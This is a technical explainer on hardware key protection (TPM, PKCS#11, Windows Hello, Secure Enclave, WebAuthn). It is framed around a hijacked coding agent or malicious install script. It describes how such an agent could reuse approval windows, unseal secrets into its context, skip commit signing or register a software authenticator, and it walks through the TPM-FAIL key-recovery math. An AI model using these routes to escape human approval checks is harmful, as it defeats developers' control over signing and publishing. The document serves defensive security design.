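Decryption is the clearest case. In Wu's definitions, signing takes a private key and a message and outputs a signature, while decryption takes a private key and a ciphertext and outputs the message. Suppose a password manager encrypts the registry password so that only a key in the laptop's chip can decrypt it. The key never leaves the chip, and the chip requires a fingerprint for each decryption. The fingerprint check is a per-use gate for the key but a retrieval gate for the password, because decryption outputs the password. One approval therefore allows *r* × *T* requests. TPM unsealing, reading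 a keychain item and using a FIDO extension that outputs a secret all have this effect when the program receives a reusable value.

Signing can also fail the test. A signature on a fixed challenge is a reusable secret, even if it comes from excellent hardware. Anyone with a copy of a one-time code can use it, but the code stops working after one login.

| Operation | Output | What one approval allows |
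|---|---|---|
| **Signing a fresh challenge** | A signature for that challenge | One request |
| **Generating a one-time code** | A code that soon expires | One login |
| **Signing a fixed challenge** | A signature that works repeatedly | Requests until the service stops accepting the key |
| **Decrypting a password** | The password | Requests until someone changes the password |

Decrypting an ordinary document is less of a problem. The program can keep and share that document, but it cannot use the document to open another one, so the next decryption still needs a fingerprint.

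The service's reply can matter as much as the hardware's output. A login may require one approved signature on a fresh challenge, and the service may then return a session token that works for hours. The agent can't reuse the signature, but it now holds the token, which is a bearer secret.

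## TPM and Windows Hello keys

On most Windows PCs, the chip holding the developer's signing key would be a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others are firmware running in a protected part of the processor. A TPM carries out a fixed set of commands, such as creating a key or signing with one. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, specifies these commands. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185 of the specification, from March 2026, as the latest.

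### How a TPM creates a key

A program requests a new key with a command called TPM2_Create. It supplies three main things:

- the handle of a parent key, which is a number that identifies a key already loaded in the TPM
- an authorization value for the new key, which works like a password and can be empty
- a template that names the algorithm and sets the key's attributes

The TPM generates the key pair from its own random numbers. It returns the public key unencrypted and the private key encrypted so that only the parent key can decrypt it. A TPM has little permanent storage, so the program using the key normally saves the encrypted private key to disk. To get a signature later, the program loads the encrypted key back into the TPM, which decrypts it internally.

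A malicious install script can copy that file, but the copy is useless on another machine because only this TPM has the parent key.

### Attributes that keep a key in the chip

The TPM records yes-or-no settings, called attributes, with each key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) covers three that determine whether a copy of the private key can exist elsewhere.

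| Attribute | Meaning when set |
|---|---|
| **fixedParent** | The key cannot move to a different parent |
| **fixedTPM** | The key cannot move to a different TPM, either alone or with its parent |
| **sensitiveDataOrigin** | A TPM generated the private key itself |

Setting fixedParent alone does not keep a key in one TPM, because someone might move the parent to another TPM and the key would go with it. The TPM therefore accepts fixedTPM only on a key that also has fixedParent and whose parent has fixedTPM. If a key has neither attribute, a program that satisfies the key's policy can export it with the TPM2_Duplicate command. The TPM may output the private key unencrypted unless another attribute forbids it.

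The third attribute, sensitiveDataOrigin, is meant to indicate that the TPM generated the key. A developer who imports an existing SSH key into a TPM may still have the original on an old disk or in a backup. The program that imports a key also supplies its attributes, so sensitiveDataOrigin alone does not prove that this TPM generated the key. But the TPM will not import a key that has fixedTPM or fixedParent set. Before accepting a key, a relying party can therefore ask for a TPM-signed statement of its attributes and check that both fixedTPM and sensitiveDataOrigin are set.

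The Trusted Computing Group's standard template for a storage root key, the parent of many other keys on a machine, sets all three attributes. The Go programming language's package directory, pkg.go.dev, reproduces the template.

### Authorization without a person

According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), a TPM checks whether the caller may use a key before it runs the code for a signing command. It repeats this check for every signature, so each use of the key needs approval. Whether a person has to take part depends on what the caller must provide.

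The simplest option is for the program to send the authorization value as a password. The program can also prove that it knows the value without sending it, by computing a keyed hash (HMAC) over the command and fresh random values from both sides:

HMAC(session key ∥ authorization value, hash of the command ∥ newer random value ∥ older random value ∥ session settings)

The symbol ∥ means the values are joined. The TPM does the same calculation and compares the results. Since the random values change each time, a recording of one command will not authorize another.

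A key can also have a policy, which is a list of conditions that the TPM stores as a single hash. The caller starts a policy session with a value *P* of all zeros and satisfies the conditions in turn. After each one, the TPM updates the value:

*P*(new) = Hash(*P*(old) ∥ the condition)

If the final *P* matches the stored hash, the TPM allows the command. A condition might be that the PC started with the expected software, or that the caller is requesting a signature rather than some other operation.

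When the userWithAuth attribute is set, a program can use either the authorization value or the policy for everyday operations such as signing, but when it is clear, only the policy works. The documentation of Botan, a cryptography library, describes the attribute as controlling whether a program may act "without authorization", which could suggest that it turns the check off. The more likely mistake is to write a strict policy but leave userWithAuth set with an empty authorization value, which lets any program that can reach the TPM bypass the policy.

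A TPM has no fingerprint sensor or keypad, so it cannot distinguish an authorization value typed by a person from one that a program read from a file. If the value is empty, a program can sign without the file, even if the key has the three protective attributes. The standard storage root key is meant to work without anyone present. Its template sets userWithAuth and exempts the key from the TPM's limit on wrong guesses, and programs routinely use the key without a prompt.

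A developer who wants a person to approve use of a TPM key can write a policy that requires a signature from a second device, such as a fingerprint reader with its own private key. The reader signs a random value from the TPM and can also sign a hash of the exact command, which limits the approval to one signature on one piece of data. The developer needs a suitable reader and has to plan for it when creating the key.

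### Unsealing a token and signing with a key

The same TPM could protect both credentials from the release example. To store the registry token, a program passes it to TPM2_Create as data, which the specification calls sealing. To use it, the upload program goes through these steps:

1. The program loads the sealed object and calls TPM2_Unseal. The inputs, as tpm2-tss' *Esys_Unseal(3)* lists them for programmers, are the object's handle and the sessions that authorize its use.
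2. The TPM checks the authorization value or policy.
3. The TPM checks that the object is sealed data. The reference code that the Trusted Computing Group published in 2014 returns an error if the object has the wrong type or attributes, so a program cannot use this command to extract a signing key.
4. The TPM returns the token.

The manual for *tpm2_unseal(1)*, a common command-line tool from tpm2-tools, describes the data as returned "in clear". The tool prints the data to the terminal unless the user names an output file. If a coding agent runs the tool without naming one, the secret enters the model's context.

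For the signing key, the program calls TPM2_Sign:

1. The program sends the key's handle, its authorization, a hash of the data to be signed and the signature scheme it wants.
2. The TPM checks the authorization in the same way as before.
3. The TPM checks that the key is a signing key and that the hash and scheme suit it. Some keys also sign the TPM's own statements about itself. For those, the program must include a ticket showing that the TPM computed the hash, since otherwise a program could get a forged statement signed.
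4. The TPM returns the signature.

| | TPM2_Unseal | TPM2_Sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | The handle of a sealed object | The handle of a key, a hash and a scheme |
| **Authorization** | Authorization value or policy | Authorization value or policy |
| **Output** | The stored data | A signature on the hash |
| **Reusable elsewhere** | Yes, if the data is a token or password | Only if the service accepts repeated signatures |

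The protective attributes do less for a sealed token than for a signing key. If a program sets fixedTPM and fixedParent on the sealed object, the encrypted copy on the disk will work only with this TPM. The attribute sensitiveDataOrigin has to be clear because the token came from outside the TPM. But TPM2_Unseal returns the token as an ordinary string, and the attributes no longer apply to it. The fingerprint policy described above would therefore control every use of the signing key but only the retrieval of the token.

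### PKCS#11 logins

Many programs use a TPM through PKCS#11 instead of sending it commands directly. This programming interface also works with smart cards and with hardware security modules, the larger devices that companies use to hold keys, so a developer can replace a smart card with a TPM without rewriting the program that requests signatures. The standards body OASIS maintains PKCS#11, and its *PKCS 11 TC* page announces version 3.1 as a published standard.

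A program using PKCS#11 typically opens a session with the device and logs in with a PIN. It then searches for the key and receives only a handle for it. For each signature, the program calls C_SignInit to select the key and C_Sign to get the signature.

After logging in, the program can normally call these two functions any number of times. The login applies to all of the program's sessions with the device and lasts until the program logs out or closes the last session, so the approval window has no fixed end. An attacker who keeps the session open all day can get as many signatures as they could send requests with a copied token at the same rate. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested an agent with such a device and warn in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that any request in a valid session succeeds.

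PKCS#11 has an attribute to prevent this, CKA_ALWAYS_AUTHENTICATE. Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects*, a copy of part of an older version of the standard, explains that the attribute makes the user provide a PIN for each use of the key, including each signature or decryption. To sign, the program calls C_SignInit, logs in again for that operation, then calls C_Sign. OASIS's *C_SetPIN with multiple PINs; authenticated CKO_DATA handling*, a 2019 mailing list discussion, quotes the same procedure from version 3.0. Separate attributes control whether the private key can leave the device in readable form, so a key can be non-extractable and still need only one PIN entry a day.

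The additional PIN checks do not guarantee that a person is present. On an ordinary PC, the user types the PIN into a program, which passes it to the device. A program that remembers the PIN, or malware that captures it, can submit it again for every signature. A device with its own keypad avoids this because PKCS#11 lets the program leave out the PIN and have the device collect it directly.

The rule that the hardware enforces can also differ from the key's attribute. A 2016 comment on an OASIS mailing list gives the example of PIV cards, the US government's standard identity cards. A PIV card requires a PIN check immediately before it uses its signing key, but an ordinary login can count as that check. The first signature after a login may therefore need no second PIN, even though the key's attribute calls for one. This does little harm because the card still requires a new check for the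 next signature. It would be much worse if only the PKCS#11 library on the PC enforced the attribute, because malware could bypass the library and send commands directly to the hardware.

### How Windows Hello creates its keys

Windows Hello lets people sign in to Windows with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. It can protect either a password or a private key. In an FAQ, Microsoft says Windows Hello stores the user name and password and releases them when the biometric check passes. It says Windows Hello for Business, the version for organisations, uses asymmetric keys that require a PIN or biometrics.

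Microsoft's *How Windows Hello for Business works* states that personal Microsoft accounts also require key pairs, so home PCs cannot all be using stored passwords. The sign-in prompt does not show whether an account uses a key pair or a stored password, so a developer has to check.

In the business version, the user first signs in to the identity provider, the service that manages the organisation's accounts, using more than one form of authentication. The user then provides a fingerprint or face scan, if the PC supports one, and chooses a PIN. Windows generates a key pair, protects the private key with the TPM if the PC has one, and registers the public key with the identity provider. Microsoft says the private key cannot be exported.

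Several layers of keys connect the PIN to a signature:

- Each method of unlocking has its own protector key, so a user with a PIN, a fingerprint and a face scan has three.
- Each protector key encrypts a separate copy of a single authentication key.
- The authentication key unlocks the user ID keys, which sign requests to the identity provider.

Microsoft calls the collection of keys a container, although no single file or folder holds it. This arrangement lets a user register a new fingerprint without replacing the keys that services already recognise. Changing a password does not affect the container either. When the user resets the PIN, Windows generates a new authentication key and re-encrypts everything the old key protected.

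On a PC with a TPM, Windows seals a copy of the authentication key using the PIN as an input. Unsealing returns the key for Windows Hello's own use. The PIN therefore controls the release of a secret within Windows Hello, but applications receive only the results of key operations, such as signatures. Windows does not store the PIN or send it to the identity provider.

Unlike a PIN, a fingerprint is never read exactly the same way twice, so Windows compares each reading with a stored template. The templates stay on the PC in an encrypted database, or on the sensor if it does its own matching. The TPM takes no part in the comparison, so it relies on other components to report whether the finger matched.

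### Signing in and later requests

At sign-in, the user enters the PIN or touches the sensor, and Windows uses a user ID key to sign a challenge from the identity provider. The provider then returns a token for access to other services.

Once the container is unlocked, applications can use specific programming interfaces to ask Windows Hello to sign or decrypt data with the keys. Windows Hello returns the result, but applications cannot read the keys. Microsoft says that access through these interfaces "doesn't require explicit validation through a user gesture". One PIN entry or fingerprint can therefore cover many later signatures, which makes this an approval window by default.

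An application can have Windows ask for the PIN or biometrics again even when the PC is already unlocked. Microsoft gives the example of an application configured to require this every time it performs a particular operation. This works well for preventing a passer-by from approving a payment in a banking app on an unattended laptop.

The Windows Hello check works less well against malicious code because, in Microsoft's description, the application decides whether to request it, and a hijacked agent has no reason to do so. In the release example, the developer would want a prompt for every signature by any program that uses the key, including programs the developer did not install on purpose. The developer could quickly expose an approval window by having the agent sign twice in a row and counting the prompts. Two prompts would be only weak evidence of a per-use gate, since another program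 might be able to request a signature without a prompt.

### Keys protected only by software

Windows Hello does not always use a TPM. If the PC lacks one, or if the organisation's settings allow it, Windows can create the keys in software and store them encrypted on the disk. The user sees much the same prompt either way, but a private key created in software is much less secure. An organisation that wants to guarantee hardware keys has to configure a policy that requires them.

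Without a TPM, Windows encrypts the authentication key with a key derived from the PIN. An attacker who obtains the encrypted files can try PINs on another computer as fast as that computer allows. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, so trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take under 17 minutes.

With a TPM, an attacker must guess on the original chip, which counts failures. Windows normally sets a TPM 2.0 to lock after 32 failures and to subtract one from the count every ten minutes. At that rate, a million guesses would take about 19 years. TechTarget's *Comparing Windows Hello vs Windows Hello for Business* reports that Microsoft recommends the TPM partly because it protects against this kind of guessing.

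A software key can also be stolen while it is in use, even if the PIN is long. To sign, Windows must decrypt the private key in the PC's ordinary memory, where code with enough privileges can copy it.

### TPM-FAIL

A TPM can also leak a key through a flaw in how it signs. *TPM-FAIL* (November 2019) describes attacks that recovered private keys from TPMs without opening them. The researchers timed many signatures from several manufacturers' TPMs. On an Intel firmware TPM and a separate chip made by STMicroelectronics, the signing time varied slightly with a secret number used in the calculation.

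The affected schemes included ECDSA. For each signature, ECDSA picks a new secret random number *k*. If *d* is the private key, *h* the hash of the message, *r* a public value computed from *k*, and *n* a public constant, the second part of the signature is:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*

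As a toy example, take *n* = 23, *d* = 5, *k* = 3, *r* = 7 and *h* = 4. The inverse of 3 modulo 23 is 8, so *s* = 8 × 39 mod 23 = 13. An attacker who knows that *k* is 3 computes 13 × 3 − 4 = 35, then multiplies by 10 (the inverse of 7) to recover the private key, 350 mod 23 = 5.

The timings showed only which signatures used a *k* that began with several zero bits, because the TPM finished those sooner. About one random number in 16 begins with four zero bits, so 1,300 signatures should include about 81 such signatures. Each reveals four bits of its *k*, about 324 bits in total, which is more than the 256 bits of the private key. The researchers combined this partial information using lattice methods, which search for unusually small solutions to a set of equations.

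The attack on the Intel TPM took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes. It also worked on the STMicroelectronics chip with fewer than 40,000 signatures, although that chip had passed a formal security certification. The researchers also attacked a virtual private network (VPN) server that used a TPM key to identify itself. They recovered the key over the network by timing about 45,000 handshakes, without running any code on the server.

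By the time *TPM-FAIL* appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2020, Intel had released corrected firmware, in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics had produced a corrected version. These fixes make the signing time independent of *k*, so the attack no longer works on an updated PC, but they do not help if an attacker has already recovered a key. The results still show that fixedTPM only restricts which commands may output a key, since the keys leaked through signing times even though the TPMs enforced that restriction.

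Requiring approval for each signature would also slow this attack. The fastest attacks on the Intel TPM used administrator privileges to get precise timings, and an ordinary program needed more signatures. With no presence check on the key, malware can collect signatures without the developer noticing. If every signature needed a touch and the developer approved twelve a day, collecting even 1,300 would take more than three months.

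## Secure Enclave keys and keychain secrets on Apple devices

On a Mac, the developer in the release example could protect both credentials with the same fingerprint, storing the registry token in the keychain as a password and keeping the signing key in the Secure Enclave. The person, sensor and computer are the same in both cases, so any difference in what a thief can take comes from what Apple's software returns after the fingerprint matches.

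### Reading a password

Apple's sample code for a protected password works like this:

1. The program calls `SecAccessControlCreateWithFlags` to make an access control object, which lists the conditions for using an item. Here the condition is the `userPresence` flag.
2. The program passes the token and these conditions to `SecItemAdd`, and the keychain encrypts the token and saves it.
3. When it is time to publish, the program calls `SecItemCopyMatching` with `kSecReturnData` set to true, which requests the stored value.
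4. The system shows a prompt with the program's name and a reason that the program supplies.
5. The developer touches the sensor, and the Enclave reports a match.
6. `SecItemCopyMatching` returns the token.

Besides checking the fingerprint, the Secure Enclave takes part in every read of the secret. According to Apple's *Keychain data protection*, this is because the keychain encrypts each secret value with a key that "always requires a round trip through the Secure Enclave". But each read still puts the token itself in the memory of an ordinary program.

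The sample also marks the password as belonging to one device. This keeps it out of iCloud, Apple's online storage, and prevents it from being restored to a new device from a backup. Like the TPM's protective attributes on a sealed token, the setting applies to the stored item and does not affect the copy the program has read.

### Signing with an Enclave key

For the signing key, the program makes a similar series of calls:

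1. It creates an access control object with two flags, `privateKeyUsage` and `biometryAny`.
2. It calls `SecKeyCreateRandomKey` with an attribute that selects the Secure Enclave. The Enclave generates the key pair, and the program gets a reference to the private key.
3. To sign a commit later, the program calls `SecItemCopyMatching` again, but with `kSecReturnRef`, which requests the reference.
4. The program passes the reference and the commit's data to `SecKeyCreateSignature`.
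5. The system reads the key's conditions and shows the fingerprint prompt.
6. After a match, the Enclave computes the signature, and the program receives it.

| | Keychain password | Enclave key |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored on disk** | The encrypted token | An encoded key that only this Enclave can use |
| **In the program's memory afterwards** | The token in readable form | The reference, the data and the signature |
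| **What a thief can do with a copy of that memory** | Use the token from any computer until it stops working | Show the signature on that one commit |

When a developer approves the use of an ordinary private key in the keychain, they are approving the release of a secret, because the program holds the key in readable form while signing. The developer may see the same prompt for a Secure Enclave key, but Touch ID controls each use only if the program created the key in the Enclave.

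Apple also combines both arrangements in one object. *Streamline local authorization flows*, a talk for app developers, introduces "rights", which a program can save with a set of conditions. Each saved right has its own Enclave key, and the program can attach one secret to it. A single fingerprint then lets the program sign with the key and read the secret. Malware that took over the program at that moment could copy the secret to another machine, but it could use the key only on that Mac.

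### Limits on Enclave keys

According to Apple, the Enclave works only with keys on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. It can't import keys, so it has to create each one itself, and only the Enclave that created a key can use it.

The Secure Enclave doesn't accept imported keys, so an Enclave key never existed as a file and has no leftover copies, as an imported TPM key can. However, a developer with an established SSH key has to create a new one and register it with every service, and do so again with each new Mac.

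The restriction to P-256 causes little trouble with SSH. Botanica's *sod* (2026), a software company's announcement of its own Enclave-based SSH tool, says that any SSH server from the last decade accepts P-256 keys. The restriction is also loosening. Apple describes it for an older programming interface, but *SecureEnclave*, Apple's reference page for a newer one, also lists ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM requires macOS 26 or later and cannot sign anything. Secretive, an app that manages SSH keys in the Enclave, offers quantum-resistant ML-DSA keys for signatures on the same version of macOS.

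A developer can also end up with an exportable key by choosing the wrong option. macOS 26 has a built-in command for creating SSH keys with the Enclave's help. *Native Secure Enclave backed ssh keys on MacOS* (arianvp, 2025) shows that the key type `p-256-ne` produces a key inside the Enclave, whereas `p-256` produces one that the Enclave only encrypts. The developer can export a `p-256` key to a password-protected file and load it on another Mac. Both types can require Touch ID.

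### Flags that require a person

Apple's *SecAccessControlCreateFlags* lists the conditions that a program can attach to a password or key.

| Flag | What the person must do |
|---|---|
| **`privateKeyUsage` alone** | Nothing |
| **`userPresence`** | Pass a fingerprint or face check, or enter the passcode |
| **`biometryAny`** | Use any enrolled finger or face, including one added later |
| **`biometryCurrentSet`** | Use a finger or face that was already enrolled when the program created the item |
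| **`devicePasscode`** | Enter the passcode |
| **`watch`** | Approve on an Apple Watch |

A program can combine conditions with `and` or `or`, for example to demand both a fingerprint and the passcode.

An Enclave key cannot sign without the `privateKeyUsage` flag, but the flag does not require a person to approve the signature. Apple's basic example of creating an Enclave key uses this flag alone, so a programmer who copies the example gets a key that signs without a prompt.

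The example restricts the key to when the device is unlocked, but this is a weak substitute for a presence check. A developer who unlocks a Mac in the morning and works on it until lunch has met the condition for every signature in between, including any that a hijacked agent requests.

`biometryCurrentSet` is stricter than `biometryAny`. Someone who learns the passcode could enrol their own finger and then use a `biometryAny` key. With `biometryCurrentSet`, changing the enrolled fingers makes the key unusable, and the owner has to create another.

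Apple's documentation is inconsistent about whether `biometryAny` accepts the passcode. The article on Enclave keys mentions a fallback passcode, while the list of flags mentions only Touch ID and Face ID. A developer who needs to exclude the passcode should test this on the target device.

### Two ways to reuse a fingerprint

Even when a flag requires the user to authenticate, a program can sometimes avoid a new prompt. Apple provides two mechanisms for this, and programmers often confuse them because both belong to `LAContext`, an authentication context object that represents one round of checking who the user is.

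The context's `touchIDAuthenticationAllowableReuseDuration` setting lets a recent device unlock count as the fingerprint check, so someone who has just unlocked a phone does not have to touch the sensor again. The default is zero, which turns reuse off, and the maximum is five minutes. Apple says the grace period "applies specifically to device unlock with Touch ID", so reading a keychain item does not start a new one.

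Suppose a program sets the maximum and creates a new context for each read, and the developer unlocks the Mac with a fingerprint at 09:00:

- A read at 09:04 needs no prompt.
- A read at 09:06 needs a fingerprint.
- A read at 09:07 needs another, because the touch at 09:06 did not unlock the Mac.

The silent read at 09:04 is the risky one, because the developer touched the sensor to open the laptop and may not have known that a program was about to read a password.

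The other mechanism is to reuse a context, as Apple's *kSecUseAuthenticationContext* describes. If the program supplies no context, the system creates one, uses it once and discards it. If the program supplies a context that has already passed a check, the operation succeeds without a prompt. If the supplied context has not yet passed a check, the system prompts the user, and the program may then reuse the context for later operations.

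According to Apple's talk, once a program has attached an authenticated context to its reference to an Enclave key, the user doesn't have to do anything for later signatures "until the LAContext is invalidated". The program can invalidate the context, and quitting the program also ends it. Apple gives no time limit in the talk or in the three rules. A program that kept a context from 09:06 until 17:00 could sign throughout that time after one touch, and the number of signatures would depend on how often it made requests, as with any approval window.

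Setting the reuse duration to zero therefore does not guarantee a prompt for each signature. A developer who ran into this asked on Apple's forum how long an authenticated context lasts, in a post titled *LAContext and its usage in context of Local Authentication*. The post quotes a comment from Apple's sample code, which warns that a reused context succeeds without testing biometrics again and that this is "usually not what you want."

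Real behaviour may not always match the rules. In *Does accessing multiple Keychain items with .userPresence force multiple biometric prompts*, sschmitt sq reported the opposite problem, where every keychain read brought up a new prompt even though the reads shared one context and came seconds apart. This is one user's report, and an extra prompt doesn't weaken security, but it is another reason to count prompts on a real device.

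Apple's design still restricts malware more than the default in Windows Hello, where an application that skips the check can get signatures from an unlocked container. On a Mac, the condition is attached to the key, so no program can get the first signature without meeting it. However, the program controls how many signatures follow from one check.

### A coding agent's commit

Secretive puts an ssh-agent in front of Enclave keys. Like the standard ssh-agent, it accepts signing requests through a socket, but it has no key file for malware to copy. The software developer Phil Haack uses it to sign commits that Claude Code makes on his Mac, and he described the setup in July 2026 on his blog, Haacked. A commit goes through these steps:

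1. Claude Code runs `git commit`. Haack has configured git to sign every commit.
2. Git starts ssh-keygen, the standard SSH key tool, and gives it the commit's data and the public key to use.
3. An environment variable holds the address of Secretive's socket, and ssh-keygen sends the signing request there.
4. Secretive finds the matching key and requests a signature from the Enclave.
5. The Touch ID prompt appears, and Haack touches the sensor.
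6. The Enclave signs. Secretive returns the signature through the socket, and git writes it into the commit.
7. GitHub checks the signature against the public key that Haack registered, and marks the commit as verified.

Claude Code can read the public key, the socket's address and the finished signature, but it still has to ask Secretive to sign each new commit. The person approving the request at the sensor may not be able to tell what the commit contains.

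According to Secretive's documentation, the keychain lets only the app that created a key use it, so requests to use Haack's key must go through Secretive. A malicious install script cannot call the Enclave with the key directly, but it can send requests to the socket that git uses. Two of Secretive's settings determine how it responds to those requests.

Users choose whether to turn on "Requires Authentication" when they create a key. Haack warns that without it, the Enclave signs silently for any process running under the user's account. Users cannot turn it on later, so a developer who missed it has to create a new key and register that instead. This restriction also protects users, because malware cannot turn the check off for an existing key.

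Secretive offers the other setting when it asks for approval. The user can keep the approval active for a while, and Secretive signs without a prompt during that period. This is convenient when an agent is making many small commits, but Secretive does not limit the approval to git or to the agent. Haack advises keeping the period short.

Suppose the agent makes 20 commits in ten minutes and an install script sends one request of its own in the middle.

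| Secretive's settings | Prompts for the 20 commits | The script's request |
|---|---|---|
| **No authentication required** | 0 | Succeeds without a prompt |
| **Authentication required, no window** | 20 | Brings up a prompt, which the developer can refuse |
| **Authentication required, window covering all ten minutes** | 1 | Succeeds without a prompt |

In all three cases the key stays in the Enclave. Secretive also shows a notification each time a program uses a key. This may help the developer notice the script's request, but the notification alone does not stop the signature.

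If the developer also uses the key to log in to servers, the script could request a signature on a login challenge instead of a commit and get into a server. With separate keys for commits and logins, and no approval window on the login key, approving a burst of commits would not also give the script access to the servers.

Botanica's tool, sod, asks for Touch ID or the passcode for every signature. Botanica says that the Enclave enforces this, "not our code". The Enclave does require a check, and malware with access to sod's socket cannot bypass it. But Apple's rules on contexts suggest that how often the user is checked depends partly on the program, since sod could have kept an authenticated context and signed repeatedly. A developer who relies on a prompt for each signature is therefore trusting the SSH agent as well as the chip.

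### When the developer is away

Approving every signature is awkward when the agent runs unattended. Haack leaves Claude Code running on his main Mac while he walks to a coffee shop, and any commit would then have to wait for his fingerprint. He can see the prompt on his iPad through screen sharing but cannot answer it, because Secretive accepts approval only at the Mac.

He solved this by signing with the device in his hands. Each of his devices has its own Enclave key, and GitHub has all the public keys. When he connects to the Mac over SSH, his scripts redirect the Mac's signing requests through that connection to the iPad or a second laptop. He approves them there with Face ID or his Apple Watch, and no private key moves between devices.

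While Haack is connected, the redirection lets anyone with administrator control of the Mac send signing requests to the device he is carrying. He accepts this because the Mac is his own and each request still needs his approval, but he would not do the same with a shared server.

The scripts also failed once, when Haack accidentally connected the Mac to itself. Requests that should have reached him went back to the Mac's own Secretive, and git waited for a touch while nobody was at the Mac. With a retrieval gate, such a mistake would have gone unnoticed if the agent already held the secret.

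If Haack cannot connect at all, he commits without a signature and signs the whole batch when he gets home, with a Touch ID prompt for each commit. He skips signing with git's ordinary `--no-gpg-sign` option, which a coding agent can also use. Secretive can prevent an agent from signing without approval, but only a repository that rejects unsigned commits can prevent the agent from publishing them.

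## FIDO security keys and passkeys

GitHub marks Haack's commits as verified because each signature matches the public key he registered. It would do the same if he had created the key without requiring Touch ID, because a Secure Enclave signature, like an ordinary TPM signature, doesn't record whether anyone touched the sensor. The presence check happens on the developer's computer, and the service can't confirm that it took place.

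A FIDO authenticator records in every signature whether a person was present and whether it verified who they were, so the service can reject a signature made without a person present. The authenticator can be a security key, which connects by USB or radio, or part of a phone or laptop.

### One WebAuthn login

Websites use FIDO authenticators through WebAuthn. The current version of the standard is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), from the web's main standards body. Suppose the package registry has a website at registry.example, and the developer has already registered a security key there. A login goes through these steps:

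1. The registry generates a random challenge and sends it to the login page, which passes it to the browser.
2. The browser writes a short text called the client data. It contains the type of request, the challenge and the origin, which is the address of the page that made the request.
3. The browser hashes the client data and sends the hash to the security key, along with the site's identifier, normally its domain name.
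4. The security key looks for a private key that it created for that identifier.
5. The developer touches the security key, and also enters a PIN if the registry requires user verification.
6. The security key puts together a second piece of data, called the authenticator data, and signs it together with the hash from step 3.
7. The browser returns the client data, the authenticator data and the signature to the page, which sends them to the registry.

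In a basic login, the authenticator data is 37 bytes long:

| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| **Site identifier** | 32 bytes | The SHA-256 hash of the registry's identifier |
| **Flags** | 1 byte | Whether a person was present, whether the device verified them, and other yes-or-no facts |
| **Counter** | 4 bytes | A number that rises with each signature |

The security key signs these 37 bytes followed by the 32-byte hash of the client data, 69 bytes in total:

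authenticator data ∥ SHA-256(client data)

Each flag is one bit of the flags byte. In Microsoft's code for websites that accept passkeys (*Passkeys\AuthenticatorDataFlags.cs*), "user present" has the value 1 and "user verified" has the value 4, so a touch alone gives a flags byte of 1 and a touch with a PIN gives 5.

The main difference from an ordinary TPM or Enclave key is that a FIDO authenticator writes this byte itself. A program can use an ordinary key to sign any data, including a false statement that a person was present. With FIDO, if a program changes the flags after the authenticator signs them, the signature no longer matches.

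The login resists phishing because the browser supplies the origin. Suppose a fake page at registry-login.example obtains a real challenge from the registry and passes it to the developer's browser. The browser requests a key for the fake page's domain, and the security key doesn't have one.

A malicious install script could get around this by taking the browser's place. The security key receives only the hash of the client data, and some operating systems let ordinary programs communicate with the device directly. The script could get a challenge from the registry, write client data with the correct origin and request a signature from the security key. The developer would still have to touch the device.

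### What the service has to check

The flags only help if the service reads them. W3C gives a long list of checks for each login, and these matter most here:

| The registry checks that | Otherwise it might accept |
|---|---|
| **The challenge is the one it issued for this login** | A replayed signature |
| **The request type is a login** | A signature made for another purpose, such as registering a key |
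| **The origin and site identifier are its own** | A signature made for another site |
| **The "user present" flag is on** | A signature made without a touch |
| **The "user verified" flag is on, if it requires verification** | A touch by someone who found or stole the security key |
| **The signature matches the registered public key** | A forgery |

If all the checks pass, the registry logs the developer in, usually by giving the browser a cookie.

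WebAuthn always requires a presence test, but other systems that use the same devices may make it optional. Some devices may therefore be able to sign without a touch, but they leave the "user present" flag off when they do. The registry's check of that flag makes such a signature useless.

User verification is optional even in WebAuthn. By default, a website's request marks verification as "preferred", and the login still succeeds without it. A website that needs verification has to mark it as "required" and check on its own server that the response has the user-verified flag set. Malware on the laptop could change "required" to "discouraged" before the request reached the security key, but it couldn't set the missing flag in the response.

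The two flags also protect against different attacks. Malware that captures the PIN as the developer types it could pass user verification on its own, but it would still need someone to touch the security key. Someone who steals the key can touch it but may not know the PIN.

W3C also says that the first time a key reports a verified user, the service should not rely on the flag until the user has proved their identity in another way of similar strength. Otherwise, a thief who found a security key without a PIN could set one, and the key would then correctly report that it had verified its user.

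The counter is meant to reveal copied keys. Suppose the last number the registry received was 41, and a thief has an exact copy of the device's contents. The thief logs in, and the copy sends 42. When the developer next logs in, their own device also sends 42, and the registry detects that the number has not risen. According to W3C, this doesn't show which device is the copy, and the cause could also be a fault or two responses arriving in the wrong order. Some authenticators have no counter and always send zero.

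### Attestation

All of this assumes that the authenticator is trustworthy. Anyone can write a program that follows the same protocol and sets every flag without involving a person. The W3C specifies such programs, called virtual authenticators, so that developers can test websites automatically. By default, every presence test succeeds, and the testing software can read the private keys.

A hijacked agent that controlled a browser already logged in to the registry might likewise be able to register a software authenticator on the developer's account. It could then produce valid signatures with the "user present" flag set, even while the developer was away. The registry could make this harder by requiring a signature from an existing key before it accepts a new one.

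Attestation lets the registry reject software authenticators. When the developer registers a security key, the device creates a key pair and signs the new public key with an attestation key that the manufacturer installed. It also sends a certificate for the attestation key. The registry checks the certificate against a list of manufacturers it trusts and learns which model created the key. The FIDO Alliance publishes a database of authenticator models for this purpose.

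Without attestation, authenticators still report a model number, but software can copy the number of a real device. Some authenticators sign the registration with the new private key, which W3C calls self attestation. This shows that the device has the private key, but not how well the device protects it.

Websites do not receive attestation by default, and most have good reasons not to ask for it. A site that accepts only certain models will turn away users with other devices. Attestation could also help sites track people, so manufacturers often put the same attestation key in a batch of devices. A restricted list of devices seems easier to justify for a registry account that can send code to millions of computers.

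### OpenSSH's hardware-backed keys

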